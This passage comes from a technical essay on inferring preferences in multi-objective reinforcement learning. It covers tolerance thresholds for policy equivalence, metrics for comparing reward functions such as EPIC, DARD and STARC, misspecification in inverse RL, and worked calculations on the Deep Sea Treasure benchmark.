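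The correct range follows from taking square roots, applying the original argument and squaring again. If S and Q are the slack and separation in squared error, then

S ≤ δ < (√Q − √S)²,

and such a delta exists only if Q > 4S. In the example, the upper limit is (3 − 1)² = 4. The same formula holds for mean squared error, because dividing every squared distance by the number of objectives only changes the unit. For the two original mining sites, the mean squared error is 0.085 for the careless trip and 37 between the optima. The workable range runs from 0.085 up to about 33.5. A delta of 1 is therefore a different tolerance under squared error than under Euclidean distance, and a report of a threshold means little without its metric.

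### Small differences that add up

Despite its name, delta-equivalence is not in general an equivalence relation, because it need not be transitive. Suppose three policies have returns of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and delta is 1. The second policy is delta-equivalent to both of the others, but the first and third are not delta-equivalent to each other because their returns differ by 1.6.

This matters if an observer wants to sort agents into separate classes by preference, as *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with states that share an abstraction. Eleven agents might have returns of 0, 0.8, 1.6 and so on up to 8. If the observer puts every delta-equivalent pair in the same group, all eleven end up together, although the returns of the first and last differ by eight times delta.

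The same difficulty arises in economists' theory of choice. A standard example uses 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, but may still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

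Utility theory usually assumes that indifference is transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption and gave axioms for preference orderings, called semiorders, in which indifference can be intransitive. He showed that these axioms are substantially equivalent to a theory in which each level of utility has a just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. In the simplest case, a person prefers x to y if x's utility exceeds y's by more than a fixed threshold, and is indifferent if the utilities are closer than that.

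If three options have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and the just noticeable difference is 1, a person prefers the third option to the first and is indifferent between the other pairs. When d is the absolute difference between two single numbers, delta-equivalence is exactly this kind of indifference. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the standard model of choice as an idealisation that sets the just noticeable difference to zero. Exact policy equivalence similarly idealises behaviour by setting delta to zero.

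The parallel is limited because a just noticeable difference describes the person who chooses, whereas delta is the observer's decision about what to ignore. The patterns of equivalence can also differ when there are several objectives. Four policies with return vectors (0, 0), (0.9, 0), (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 0.9) form a square. With Euclidean distance and a delta of 1, each is equivalent to its two neighbours but not to the opposite corner, which is 1.27 away. Four numbers on a line cannot produce this pattern. The lowest and highest would have to be one opposite pair and the middle two the other. But if the middle two were more than 1 apart, the lowest would also be more than 1 from the third number, which should be its neighbour.

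Luce also lets the threshold change with the level of utility. An observer could similarly make delta a percentage of the return, but this can break symmetry too. A return of 95.2 is within 5 per cent of 100, since the difference is 4.8 and 5 per cent of 100 is 5. But 5 per cent of 95.2 is only 4.76, so 100 is not within 5 per cent of 95.2.

### Fixed references and cells

The observer can avoid chains of comparisons by comparing each demonstration only with a fixed set of reference policies, one optimal policy for each preference region. Two agents then share a preference if their demonstrations match the same reference.

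For this to sort agents unambiguously, no demonstration should match two references. The triangle inequality guarantees this if 2δ < D. The range derived earlier allows a larger delta, up to D − s, but only if no demonstrator exceeds the slack s. If some might, a delta between s and D/2 is safer, because an unusually careless agent may then match no reference but cannot match two. Such a delta exists whenever D > 2s, so this choice requires no larger separation than the earlier range does.

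*Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this kind of comparison with preferences instead of returns. Its method learns from existing recordings and assigns each one an approximate preference. For a given target preference, it keeps only recordings whose preferences are within a preset cosine distance of the target. Cosine distance is based on the angle between two vectors. Two of the kept recordings may have preferences on opposite sides of the target that differ more from each other than either does from the target, but this does not affect the selection because the method compares each recording only with the target.

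Another remedy is to divide the space of behaviours into cells and treat behaviours in the same cell as the same. This relation is always transitive. Researchers have used the same approach for state abstraction, which simplifies a decision problem by merging states. Approximate methods often merge two states if their values differ by less than some ε, which leads to the same problem with chains. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead sorts Q-values, the expected returns from taking each action in a state, into buckets of a fixed width. Two states count as the same if their Q-values fall into the same buckets.

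Abel and colleagues have studied both kinds of abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Abel's thesis, shows that merging states that are similar but not identical can preserve near-optimal behaviour, with a bound on the value lost. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces a class of transitive abstractions and reports that their optimal form can be computed efficiently. These results concern states, so they do not supply a threshold for comparing policies, but comparing policies involves the same choice between tolerance and cells.

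Sorting behaviours into buckets by return can separate behaviours whose returns are nearly equal but fall on either side of a border. With buckets from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, returns of 0.99 and 1.01 count as different, while 0 and 0.99 count as the same. Narrower buckets bring the members of each bucket closer together but add more borders.

In preference inference, the observer can assign each demonstration to the nearest reference policy, which creates one cell around each optimal return vector. If D > 2s, this always assigns the demonstration to the right preference region, because the true optimum is at most s away and every other optimum is at least D − s away. The observer does not need to know s or choose a delta to use this method.

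Delta is still useful because it lets an observer decline to infer a preference. Suppose an owner with customers for both minerals goes to the Mixed site and brings back (5, 5). This is 4.24 from North and 4.47 from South, so the nearest-reference rule assigns the owner to North, even though no linear weights make the Mixed site optimal. An observer who also applies a delta of 2 would reject both regions and have reason to question the assumption of linear utility.

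### Estimating returns from a finite number of runs

The observer estimates expected returns from recordings, so sampling error remains a difficulty. If the return on a single run has standard deviation σ, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of σ/√n. With σ = 3, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.3, and halving it to 0.15 takes 400 runs. The difference between two such averages of 100 runs combines both errors, so its standard error is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42.

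Suppose the observer can be confident that the measured distance is within e of the true one. The argument for the workable range then gives

s + e ≤ δ < D − s − e,

which requires D > 2(s + e). The error e can also include faults in the policy that the observer trained for the inferred weights. Lu and colleagues note that the policy of their trained agent is not necessarily optimal. Recording more runs reduces the sampling part of e, but it does nothing to reduce s. If an agent is careless in the same way every time, averaging only gives a more precise measurement of its careless behaviour.

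Errors in estimates also weaken the conclusions we can draw from a match. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that if two sets of estimated action values are within ε of each other, the true optimal values are only guaranteed to be within 3ε. This bound follows if each estimate can be wrong by up to ε, because the two errors can add 2ε to the observed difference.

Squared error is also biased. Two averages of n runs from the same policy have an expected squared difference of 2σ²/n on each objective. With σ = 3 and n = 100, this is 0.18, although the true distance is zero. If the observer instead squares the differences between single runs and then averages them, the expected result is 2σ², or 18, however many runs there are. Averaging the returns first makes the bias shrink as the number of runs grows.

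### Showing that two policies are equivalent

An ordinary significance test that finds no significant difference between two sets of returns does not show that the policies are equivalent. With few runs, the test can miss a large difference, so an observer who relied on it could declare almost any two policies equivalent by collecting too little data.

Equivalence tests, which come from clinical trials, reverse the usual burden of proof. They start from the hypothesis that the difference is at least δ in size, and the observer declares equivalence only after rejecting that hypothesis. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is above −δ and one for whether it is below δ. If each test uses a 5 per cent error rate, the observer can declare equivalence exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

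Suppose returns have a known standard deviation of 3, and delta is 1. Two experiments could produce these results:

| Runs of each policy | Observed difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −1.7 to 4.1 | −1.3 to 3.7 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

With 8 runs, the 95 per cent interval contains zero, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference. But the interval also contains 4, so the observer cannot declare equivalence. With 800 runs, the ordinary test detects a difference, but the 90 per cent interval lies well within the tolerance, so the policies are both different and delta-equivalent. The two methods disagree in both experiments, and only the equivalence test checks whether the difference is within delta.

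Eight runs could not have established equivalence, whatever their results. Even if the observed difference is zero, the 90 per cent interval fits inside the tolerance only if the standard error is below 1/1.645, or about 0.61. That requires at least 49 runs of each policy.

The test limits the chance of accepting a wrong region, but it also makes correct matches harder to accept. Suppose the true difference equals a slack of 0.4. For the observer to accept this match about 95 per cent of the time, delta must exceed 0.4 by roughly 3.3 standard errors. Delta must therefore be about 0.9 with 800 runs and about 5.3 with 8 runs. If the regions are too close together to allow a delta of 5.3, the observer needs more recordings.

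With several objectives, the observer can run the pair of tests on each one and declare equivalence only if every pair succeeds. This corresponds to a metric that takes the largest difference on any objective. Because all the tests must succeed, controlling false acceptances requires no correction for multiple testing, but each additional objective adds another chance to reject a correct match. Under Euclidean distance, the observer instead needs a joint confidence region for the differences that lies entirely within delta of zero.

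## What different metrics compare and what they guarantee

The meaning of a tolerance of delta depends on what the metric compares. A metric could compare two policies by their return vectors, the actions they choose, the states they visit, or their utility under particular weights. Coarser comparisons ignore differences that finer ones detect.

### From actions to utility

Take a fixed environment, starting state and discount factor. A policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(s, a). These probabilities and the environment together determine how often the agent takes each action in each state. Discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards gives the visit frequencies

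μ_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

If r(s, a) is the expected reward vector for taking action a in state s, the return vector is the sum over all states and actions

V_π = Σ μ_π(s, a) r(s, a),

and the utility under weights w is w · V_π.

Each quantity follows from the one before it. Policies with the same action probabilities therefore have the same visit frequencies, equal visit frequencies give equal return vectors, and equal return vectors give equal utilities. The reverse fails at every step:

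- Two policies can have the same visit frequencies but different action probabilities if they differ only in what they would do at a junction that neither ever reaches.
- Two equally long routes to the same site can have the same return vector but different visit frequencies.
- With weights of 7/12 on copper and 5/12 on zinc, return vectors of (8, 2) and (3, 9) both have a utility of 5.5.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar ordering, but they count only visits to states. They note that equal visits then guarantee equal returns only if rewards do not depend on the action. For example, two gears might take a truck to the same place but use different amounts of fuel. Zhang and colleagues consider such cases a minority, but fuel use is a natural objective in problems with several objectives, so counting actions as well is safer.

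Under linear preferences, a policy's utility depends only on its return vector and the weights. Two policies with the same utility under every choice of weights must also have the same return vector, because putting all the weight on one objective makes utility equal to the return on that objective. A finer metric also detects differences that don't affect utility under any weights. Suppose two roads north give the same return vector. The demonstrator takes the east road, and the observer infers the correct weights but trains an agent on them that takes the west road. If the observer compares the places visited, they may reject the correct inference even though the demonstrator made no mistake.

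The choice of road could still be informative. If the east road avoids a village, the demonstrator may care about noise, which the observer did not list as an objective. The observer could detect this by comparing visits but not by comparing returns on copper and zinc.

### What a tolerance guarantees

The table gives one possible distance for each level. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding probabilities. For example, the distance between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) is 0.1.

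| Compared quantity | Distance | Guarantee if the distance is at most δ |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | Largest total variation distance in any state | The probability of any event within T steps differs by at most Tδ |
| Visit frequencies | Sum of absolute differences | Returns differ by at most δ on any objective with rewards between −1 and 1 |
| Return vectors | Euclidean distance | Utilities differ by at most δ under all preference weights |
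| Utility under weights w | Absolute difference | Utilities differ by at most δ under w |

The guarantee for actions follows from pairing two agents' choices so that they match as often as their probabilities allow. In any state, the paired choices differ with probability at most δ, and until they differ, the agents can follow the same path. The agents therefore stay together for T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is at least 1 − Tδ. If δ is 0.01, the probability that they separate within 20 steps can be as high as 18 per cent. One different action may be enough to change the whole outcome, so a small tolerance on actions can allow a large difference in returns.

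Comparing visit frequencies gives a simpler guarantee. The difference in return on one objective is the sum of the differences in visit frequency, each multiplied by a reward. If every reward is between -1 and 1, the difference in return cannot exceed the sum of the absolute differences in visit frequency. A tolerance on that sum therefore limits the difference in return for every objective with rewards in that range, including any the observer has overlooked.

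### Return distance and utility

The guarantee for return vectors follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. For return vectors V₁ and V₂,

|w · V₁ − w · V₂| = |w · (V₁ − V₂)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖V₁ − V₂‖.

If the Euclidean distance between the return vectors is at most δ and the length of w is at most 1, the utilities differ by at most δ. The length of a preference weight vector is always at most 1. Each weight is between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the weight, and the squares add up to at most 1.

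Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this bound for apprenticeship learning, in which a program learns a task by watching an expert. If the program's expected feature totals are close enough to the expert's, it performs nearly as well by the expert's standards whatever the expert's weights are, so it does not need to identify them.

The bound also limits regret when an observer follows a policy whose return vector is within δ of the demonstrator's. The observer's regret is at most δ if the demonstrator is optimal, and at most m + δ if the demonstrator's mistakes lower its utility by up to m.

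The choice of metric affects how tight the guarantee is. Because preference weights sum to 1, the largest possible difference in utility is exactly the largest difference on any single objective. For the North and South sites, this is 7, while the Euclidean distance is about 8.60. An observer who wants δ to limit the loss for every preference can therefore measure similarity by the largest difference. Mean squared error gives a looser guarantee. With k objectives, a mean squared error of δ corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √(kδ), so a threshold of 1 on two objectives limits the difference in utility to about 1.41.

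The converse of the bound fails at a corner weight, where policies with equal utility can have very different return vectors. In the earlier example with return vectors (4, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 4), the first two are about 2.24 apart, but both have a utility of 8/3 at w = 1/3, and their utilities stay close near that weight. A demonstrator with w = 0.35 prefers (3, 2), while an inferred weight of 0.33 selects (4, 0). A test based on regions would count the inferred weight as wrong, even though following (4, 0) would lower the demonstrator's utility by only 0.05.

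### Units and unknown weights

Euclidean distance gives a one-unit difference the same importance on every objective. If the observer measures copper in grams instead of kilograms, differences in copper dominate the distance, even though the policies haven't changed. The bound on utility still holds in the new units, but it can be much looser for a demonstrator whose weight on copper is now very small.

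Regret avoids this arbitrary trade-off because it uses the demonstrator's own weights. Outside a simulation, though, the observer does not know them.

An observer who has narrowed the weights to a region can still bound the regret. Suppose the demonstrator's weight w is between 1/3 and 3/5, where (3, 2) is optimal. The regret from following (4, 0) instead is (3 − w) − (4 − 4w) = 3w − 1, which ranges from 0 to 0.8. Within such a region, the regret from following a fixed policy is linear in the weights, so the observer can find its maximum by checking only the vertices, even with many objectives.

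Regret cannot simply replace d in the formula for the workable range of delta, because it is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. If the true weight is 0.2 and the observer infers 0.5, the regret is 0.4, but if the true weight is 0.5 and the observer infers 0.2, it is 0.5. The triangle inequality fails for weights of 0, 0.59 and 0.61. Regret is 1 if the true weight is 0 and the observer infers 0.59, and 0.05 if the true weight is 0.59 and the observer infers 0.61. But if the true weight is 0 and the observer infers 0.61, regret is 4, which is more than the sum of the other two, 1.05.

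### A general scheme for policy metrics

Zhang and colleagues define three policy metrics with a common form:

d(π₁, π₂) = average over states s of D(F₁(s), F₂(s)).

In each state s, the metric compares the two policies' F(s), which can be the distribution of the policy's actions, of the next state, or of the return from s onwards. D measures the difference between the two distributions. The metric then averages D over states, weighting each state by a distribution p(s).

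The choice of p, which sets how much each state counts, can hide an important difference between policies. One of the paper's test environments is a grid of 25 cells where the agent earns a reward only if it moves right in one marked cell. Suppose two deterministic policies differ only in that cell. If all cells count equally, their average total variation distance is 1/25, or 0.04, even though one policy earns the reward and the other gets nothing. Giving the marked cell more weight would increase the distance, but the observer would first have to know that the cell matters.

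Zhang and colleagues suggest Kullback–Leibler divergence or maximum mean discrepancy for D. Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the earlier argument about delta does not apply to it. Maximum mean discrepancy has both properties, and an observer can estimate it directly from samples. It compares the averages of many functions under the two distributions and takes the largest difference.

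Comparing distributions of returns is also finer than comparing expected returns. A policy that always earns 5 and one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability have different return distributions but the same expected return. An observer who infers linear preferences over expected returns should ignore this difference.

In three grid environments, Zhang and colleagues compared two policies while making the environment increasingly random. The metric on actions gave the same distance throughout because the policies did not change. The metric on returns did not distinguish two policies with the same outcome, and it quickly stopped distinguishing policies as randomness increased. Only the metric on next states distinguished the policies in every setting.

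In their other experiments, the best metric depended on the task. Comparing actions worked best for limiting how much a policy changed in each training step, and comparing next states worked best for encouraging varied behaviour in an evolutionary search. They also trained a network on poorer policies to predict the returns of unfamiliar ones. In one control task, its error was 0.047 with the metric on returns, 0.091 with the one on next states and 0.137 with the one on actions. None of these experiments tested preference inference, but they give no reason to expect one metric to be best for every purpose.

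### Comparing reward functions directly

Researchers who know the true reward can compare it with the inferred reward without training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduces a distance for this purpose called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

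The states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws from distributions chosen by the researcher. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The other terms remove the effect of the next state's potential and any constant shift.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

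D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the distance, because it does not change the correlation.

One reward function gives 0, 0.4 and 1 for arriving at places A, B and C, and another gives 0, 0.6 and 1. Because these rewards depend only on the place of arrival, standardising them just subtracts each function's average. With equal weight on each place, the correlation is about 0.974 and the EPIC distance is about 0.11. The distance is positive because, as shown earlier, the two functions do not lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

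This makes EPIC a poor test of whether two weights belong to the same preference region. Suppose the standardised rewards for copper and zinc are uncorrelated and equally variable. Copper weights of 0.70 and 0.75 are then about 0.04 apart, although the equipment goes north under both. Weights of 0.57 and 0.60 are only about 0.03 apart, although the equipment goes to different sites, so no EPIC threshold can accept the first pair and reject the second. The second pair's small distance does correspond to a small regret, since an owner with a weight of 0.57 loses only 0.16 by going north instead of south.

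*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves an upper bound on the regret from optimising R₂ when the true reward is R₁:

regret ≤ 16K‖R₁‖D/(1 − γ).

K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the optimal policies make. If coverage is uniform over 100 states and four actions, K can be as large as 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000. With γ = 0.9 and ‖R₁‖ = 1, the bound is then 6.4 million times D. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret can never exceed 20, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.000003. Coverage closer to the optimal policies' transitions gives a tighter bound, but the researcher may not know those policies.

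The bound also has no converse that holds in every environment. If the next state does not depend on the agent's action and rewards depend only on the state, all policies earn the same return, so regret is zero even for opposite rewards.

### Taking the dynamics into account

EPIC's standard form uses rewards for transitions between every pair of states, including impossible ones. This can cause errors with rewards learned from data. For example, a home robot never teleports across a room, so its learned reward for doing so is likely to be arbitrary.

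*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* addresses this with DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. DARD uses a model of the environment to sample next states that the agent could reach from s or s′, instead of drawing states independently. It then calculates the correlation as EPIC does. Some sampled transitions may still be impossible, but they are much closer to those the agent could make.

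The paper tested EPIC and DARD in a simulated robot-arm task. A reward learned by regression led to an average return of 82.3, while one learned from preference comparisons led to 32.8. EPIC placed the worse reward slightly closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the better reward. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one. But the difference in DARD was small compared with the difference in return, so DARD was more useful for ranking these rewards than for predicting how much return would be lost.

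DARD also assumes that the environment will stay much the same, and it becomes sensitive to noise if all nearby transitions have almost the same reward. The paper does not bound regret.

### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, develop a family of distances with bounds in both directions. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. Its standard form removes potential shaping and also averages rewards over the possible outcomes of each action, since moving reward between those outcomes does not affect expected returns. One version is

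C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy. The next step divides the standardised reward by its size, so that positive scaling has no effect. The distance between the results is the STARC distance.

Switching from one policy to another that R₂ ranks at least as high can still lose return under R₁. This loss is measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns under R₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that the largest such loss lies between L × d and U × d, where d is the STARC distance and L and U are positive constants for that environment and version of STARC. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, but calculating an upper bound on the loss from a distance of, say, 0.1 requires knowing U.

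EPIC has no upper bound of this kind, because its bound grows with the size of the rewards. Rewards can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same return. A loss that is small relative to the rewards may then be most of what the agent could have gained.

STARC takes every pair of policies into account, so it is stricter than a comparison of optimal behaviour. In the earlier example, one state has three actions, worth 5, 4 and 0 under one reward and 5, 0 and 4 under the other. Subtracting the average of 3 gives (2, 1, −3) and (2, −3, 1). If each is divided by its length, half the distance between them is about 0.76, which is more than it would be for two uncorrelated rewards, even though the two rewards agree on the best action. An agent that switched from the second action to the third to increase the second reward would lose 4 per step under the first.

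Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC and 0.873 for another version of STARC. Seemingly minor choices can have a large effect. Changing the norms used with EPIC's standard form reduced the correlation to 0.052.

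A distance can rank rewards well and still be unsuitable for a fixed threshold. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states. The test rewards were ranked as expected, and the estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. But a shaped version of the true reward, which should have been at distance 0, had an estimated distance of 0.90, so an observer who set delta at 0.5 would have rejected an equivalent reward. The estimates were probably inflated because taking absolute values turns all noise into positive differences.

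More recent papers adapt these distances to particular uses. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity (2025)* proposes a distance for data that cover few of the possible transitions, and proves an upper bound on regret for it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning (2025)* derives its error measure from the intended application, such as planning in an environment with known transition probabilities. By that standard, an observer should choose a stricter metric for weights that must work in new environments than for weights that only need to predict behaviour in the current one.

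### Errors in the model of the demonstrator

All these metrics measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one, but they do not ensure that the inference is accurate. Its accuracy depends on a behavioural model, which is a rule that specifies which policy an agent with a given reward will follow, such as perfect optimality or Boltzmann rationality.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study what happens if this model is slightly wrong. They assume that the demonstrator's policy is always within δ of the one the model predicts, and that the observer infers a reward for which the model predicts exactly the observed policy. They prove that the error in the inferred reward is guaranteed to be at most ε if and only if the model predicts policies more than δ apart for any two rewards more than ε apart.

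This condition resembles the earlier requirement that separation be more than twice the demonstrator slack, but it lacks the factor of two because the observer matches the observed policy exactly. An observer who accepts any policy within a tolerance must allow for that tolerance as well as the demonstrator's mistakes.

Skalse and Abate then show that no continuous behavioural model meets the condition for any ε below 1 under their STARC distance, if the possible rewards include every reward of some fixed size. The result covers Euclidean distance between policies and other distances that behave similarly. Suppose every transition earns 100, and getting copper adds a tiny amount for one agent and subtracts it for another. The agents have opposite preferences, and the STARC distance between their rewards is 1. But if both are Boltzmann-rational, they barely distinguish between actions, so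 their policies are almost identical. A small error in the observed policy can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

Known objectives can rule out this kind of reward. Suppose no choice of preference weights makes all policies equally good. A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy then varies continuously with its weights, and weights that order the policies differently always produce different behaviour. Because the possible weights form a closed and bounded set, for any ε some positive δ satisfies Skalse and Abate's condition. But δ may be very small, and the argument fails if two objectives are exact opposites, because equal weights on them make every policy equally good and a slight change either way reverses the preference.

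Skalse and Abate find similar problems with the discount factor. If the observer assumes the wrong value, however close to the true one, the error in the inferred reward can be 0.5 or more, which corresponds to an angle of at least 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. The proof relies on large amounts of potential shaping. For example, shaping with a potential of 1,000 has no effect on the behaviour of an agent with γ = 0.90, but an observer who assumes γ = 0.91 is left with an unexplained difference of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. This difference grows with the potential. A similar result holds if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities.

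Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid these results. A small example shows how knowing the objectives can help. Suppose one policy earns 5 immediately on the first objective, and another earns 10 at the third step on the second. Their return vectors are (5, 0) and (0, 10γ²). With γ = 0.90, the agent switches to the second policy when its weight on the second objective exceeds about 0.382. With γ = 0.89, this threshold is about 0.387. An observer who assumes 0.89 when the true value is 0.90 is therefore wrong only about agents with weights between those two thresholds. A larger error, such as assuming γ = 0.5, moves the threshold to about 0.667.

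These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the inferred reward may still be accurate for most true rewards. They also note that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can assume the wrong amount of randomness and still infer the right ordering of policies, because this error only rescales the inferred reward.

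Preference weights that must sum to 1 do not allow this rescaling. Suppose the owner with a copper weight of 0.75 chooses between North and South, whose utilities differ by 2. With a randomness setting of 1, the owner goes north about 88 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes choices are twice as sensitive to utility infers a difference of only 1, which corresponds to a copper weight of about 0.67. The observer still predicts that the owner will prefer North to South. But if the site with 6 kg of copper and 7.5 kg of zinc opens, the observer will wrongly expect the owner to prefer it. Estimating the randomness along with the weights would avoid this error if the data can separate the two.

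The observer can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. An owner who sends equipment north because the South site is closed reveals no preference between the two sites, but an observer who believes both are open will infer a copper weight of at least 7/12. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), who show that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* studies a demonstrator that is still learning how to satisfy its preferences, and shows that the guarantee depends on which distance is used to compare rewards. Suppose an algorithm revises its estimate of the reward every round. If the distance is convex, the average of the estimates is no further from the true reward than the estimates are on average, so that single average can have the same guarantee as the sequence. Under a distance based on best responses,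 which is not convex, the paper's deterministic method weakens the guarantee by a factor equal to the number of actions.

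## A calculation on a benchmark whose preference regions are known

Deep Sea Treasure is a test problem in which a submarine trades time for treasure. Vamplew and colleagues proposed it in 2011, and *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) still calls it a standard, widely used benchmark. Researchers know its optimal returns exactly, so one can calculate which demonstrations are identified correctly at a given delta.

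### The map and its ten optimal policies

The sea is a grid 10 cells wide and 11 deep, with one treasure at the bottom of each column. The submarine starts in the top left corner and moves one cell at a time. Each step has a reward of −1 for time, and reaching a treasure adds its value and ends the run. There is no randomness and no discounting. The more valuable treasures are further away.

With the original treasure values, only the nearest and furthest treasures can be optimal under linear weights. Mannion and colleagues therefore changed the values so that each of the ten treasures is optimal for some weights, and called the result Convex Deep Sea Treasure. Lu, Mannion and Mason used this version in both of their papers.

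The treasures and steps in the table below come from the ten return vectors listed by Mannion and colleagues. The other columns and the calculations in the rest of this section are new arithmetic based on those vectors, not published results.

| Treasure | Steps | Optimal weights on treasure | Width of region | Distance to next return vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2/35 | 0.057 | 33.06 |
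| 34 | 3 | 2/35 to 1/13 | 0.020 | 24.08 |
| 58 | 5 | 1/13 to 1/11 | 0.014 | 20.10 |
| 78 | 7 | 1/11 to 1/9 | 0.020 | 8.06 |
| 86 | 8 | 1/9 to 1/7 | 0.032 | 6.08 |
| 92 | 9 | 1/7 to 1/6 | 0.024 | 20.40 |
| 112 | 13 | 1/6 to 1/5 | 0.033 | 4.12 |
| 116 | 14 | 1/5 to 1/3 | 0.133 | 6.71 |
| 122 | 17 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 0.167 | 2.83 |
| 124 | 19 | 1/2 to 1 | 0.500 | – |

To find the corner weights, let w be the weight on treasure and 1 − w the weight on time. Going to the next treasure in the list takes Δs more steps and earns ΔT more treasure. This is worthwhile if wΔT exceeds (1 − w)Δs, so the corner is at

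w = Δs/(ΔT + Δs).

Between treasures 1 and 34, this is 2/(33 + 2) = 2/35, or about 0.057. Between 122 and 124, it is 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. Each corner is larger than the one before it in the list, so every treasure has its own region.

These results agree with the intervals Lu and colleagues published in 2023, which are rounded to hundredths. For example, the published interval is 0.06 to 0.07 for treasure 34 and 0.34 to 0.50 for treasure 122. Weights of 0.20 and 0.50 fall exactly on corners, and the published intervals assign each to the smaller treasure.

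### Errors in weights and errors in returns

Treasures 124 and 122 have the widest regions, which together cover two-thirds of the possible weights. Their return vectors, (−19, 124) and (−17, 122), are also the closest pair, 2.83 apart. Treasures 1 and 34 have much narrower regions, but their return vectors are 33.06 apart.

Which regions an observer confuses therefore depends on whether the error is in the inferred weight or the measured returns. Inferring a weight of 0.09 instead of 0.07 changes the predicted trip from treasure 34 to treasure 58, while an error of 0.2 around a true weight of 0.75 changes nothing. A small error in the measured returns has the opposite effect. Two wasted steps make little difference when the alternatives are 33 apart, but they matter when the alternatives are 2.83 apart.

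An observer who tries evenly spaced weights can also miss the narrow regions. With steps of 0.05, the weights 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 lead to treasures 1, 78 and 92, so treasures 34, 58 and 86 never appear. Steps of 0.01 are small enough to reach every region, since the narrowest is 0.014 wide. Of the 101 weights from 0 to 1 at that spacing, 50 lie in the region for 124 under the published tie-breaking rule. An observer who always guessed 0.75 would therefore be right for almost half of them.

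The widths depend on the unit of treasure. If the unit were ten times as large, the last corner would move from 0.5 to 2/(0.2 + 2), or about 0.91, and the first would move from 0.057 to about 0.38. Treasure 1 would then have the widest region, although no submarine would behave differently. Designers can also set the widths by changing the map. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a version in which each optimal policy is optimal for about 10 per cent of the weights.

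### Thirty demonstrations

To test delta, suppose a submarine makes three trips to each treasure, wasting no steps on the first, one on the second and two on the third. It can waste one step by trying to move off the grid, which keeps it in place, and two by moving away and back. Lu and colleagues made flawed demonstrations for their 2023 experiments similarly, by adding one or two unnecessary steps.

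The observer measures the Euclidean distance between the return vector of each of the 30 trips and those of the ten optimal trips. An identification is correct if the trip is within delta of the optimum for its own treasure and of no other optimum. The last column below assumes that agents' weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that zero, one and two wasted steps are equally likely.

| Delta | Trips that match their own optimum | Trips that also match another | Correct identifications out of 30 | Correct share with evenly spread weights |
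|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 33% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 67% |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 29 | 94% |
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| 5 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 17% |
| 10 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 9% |

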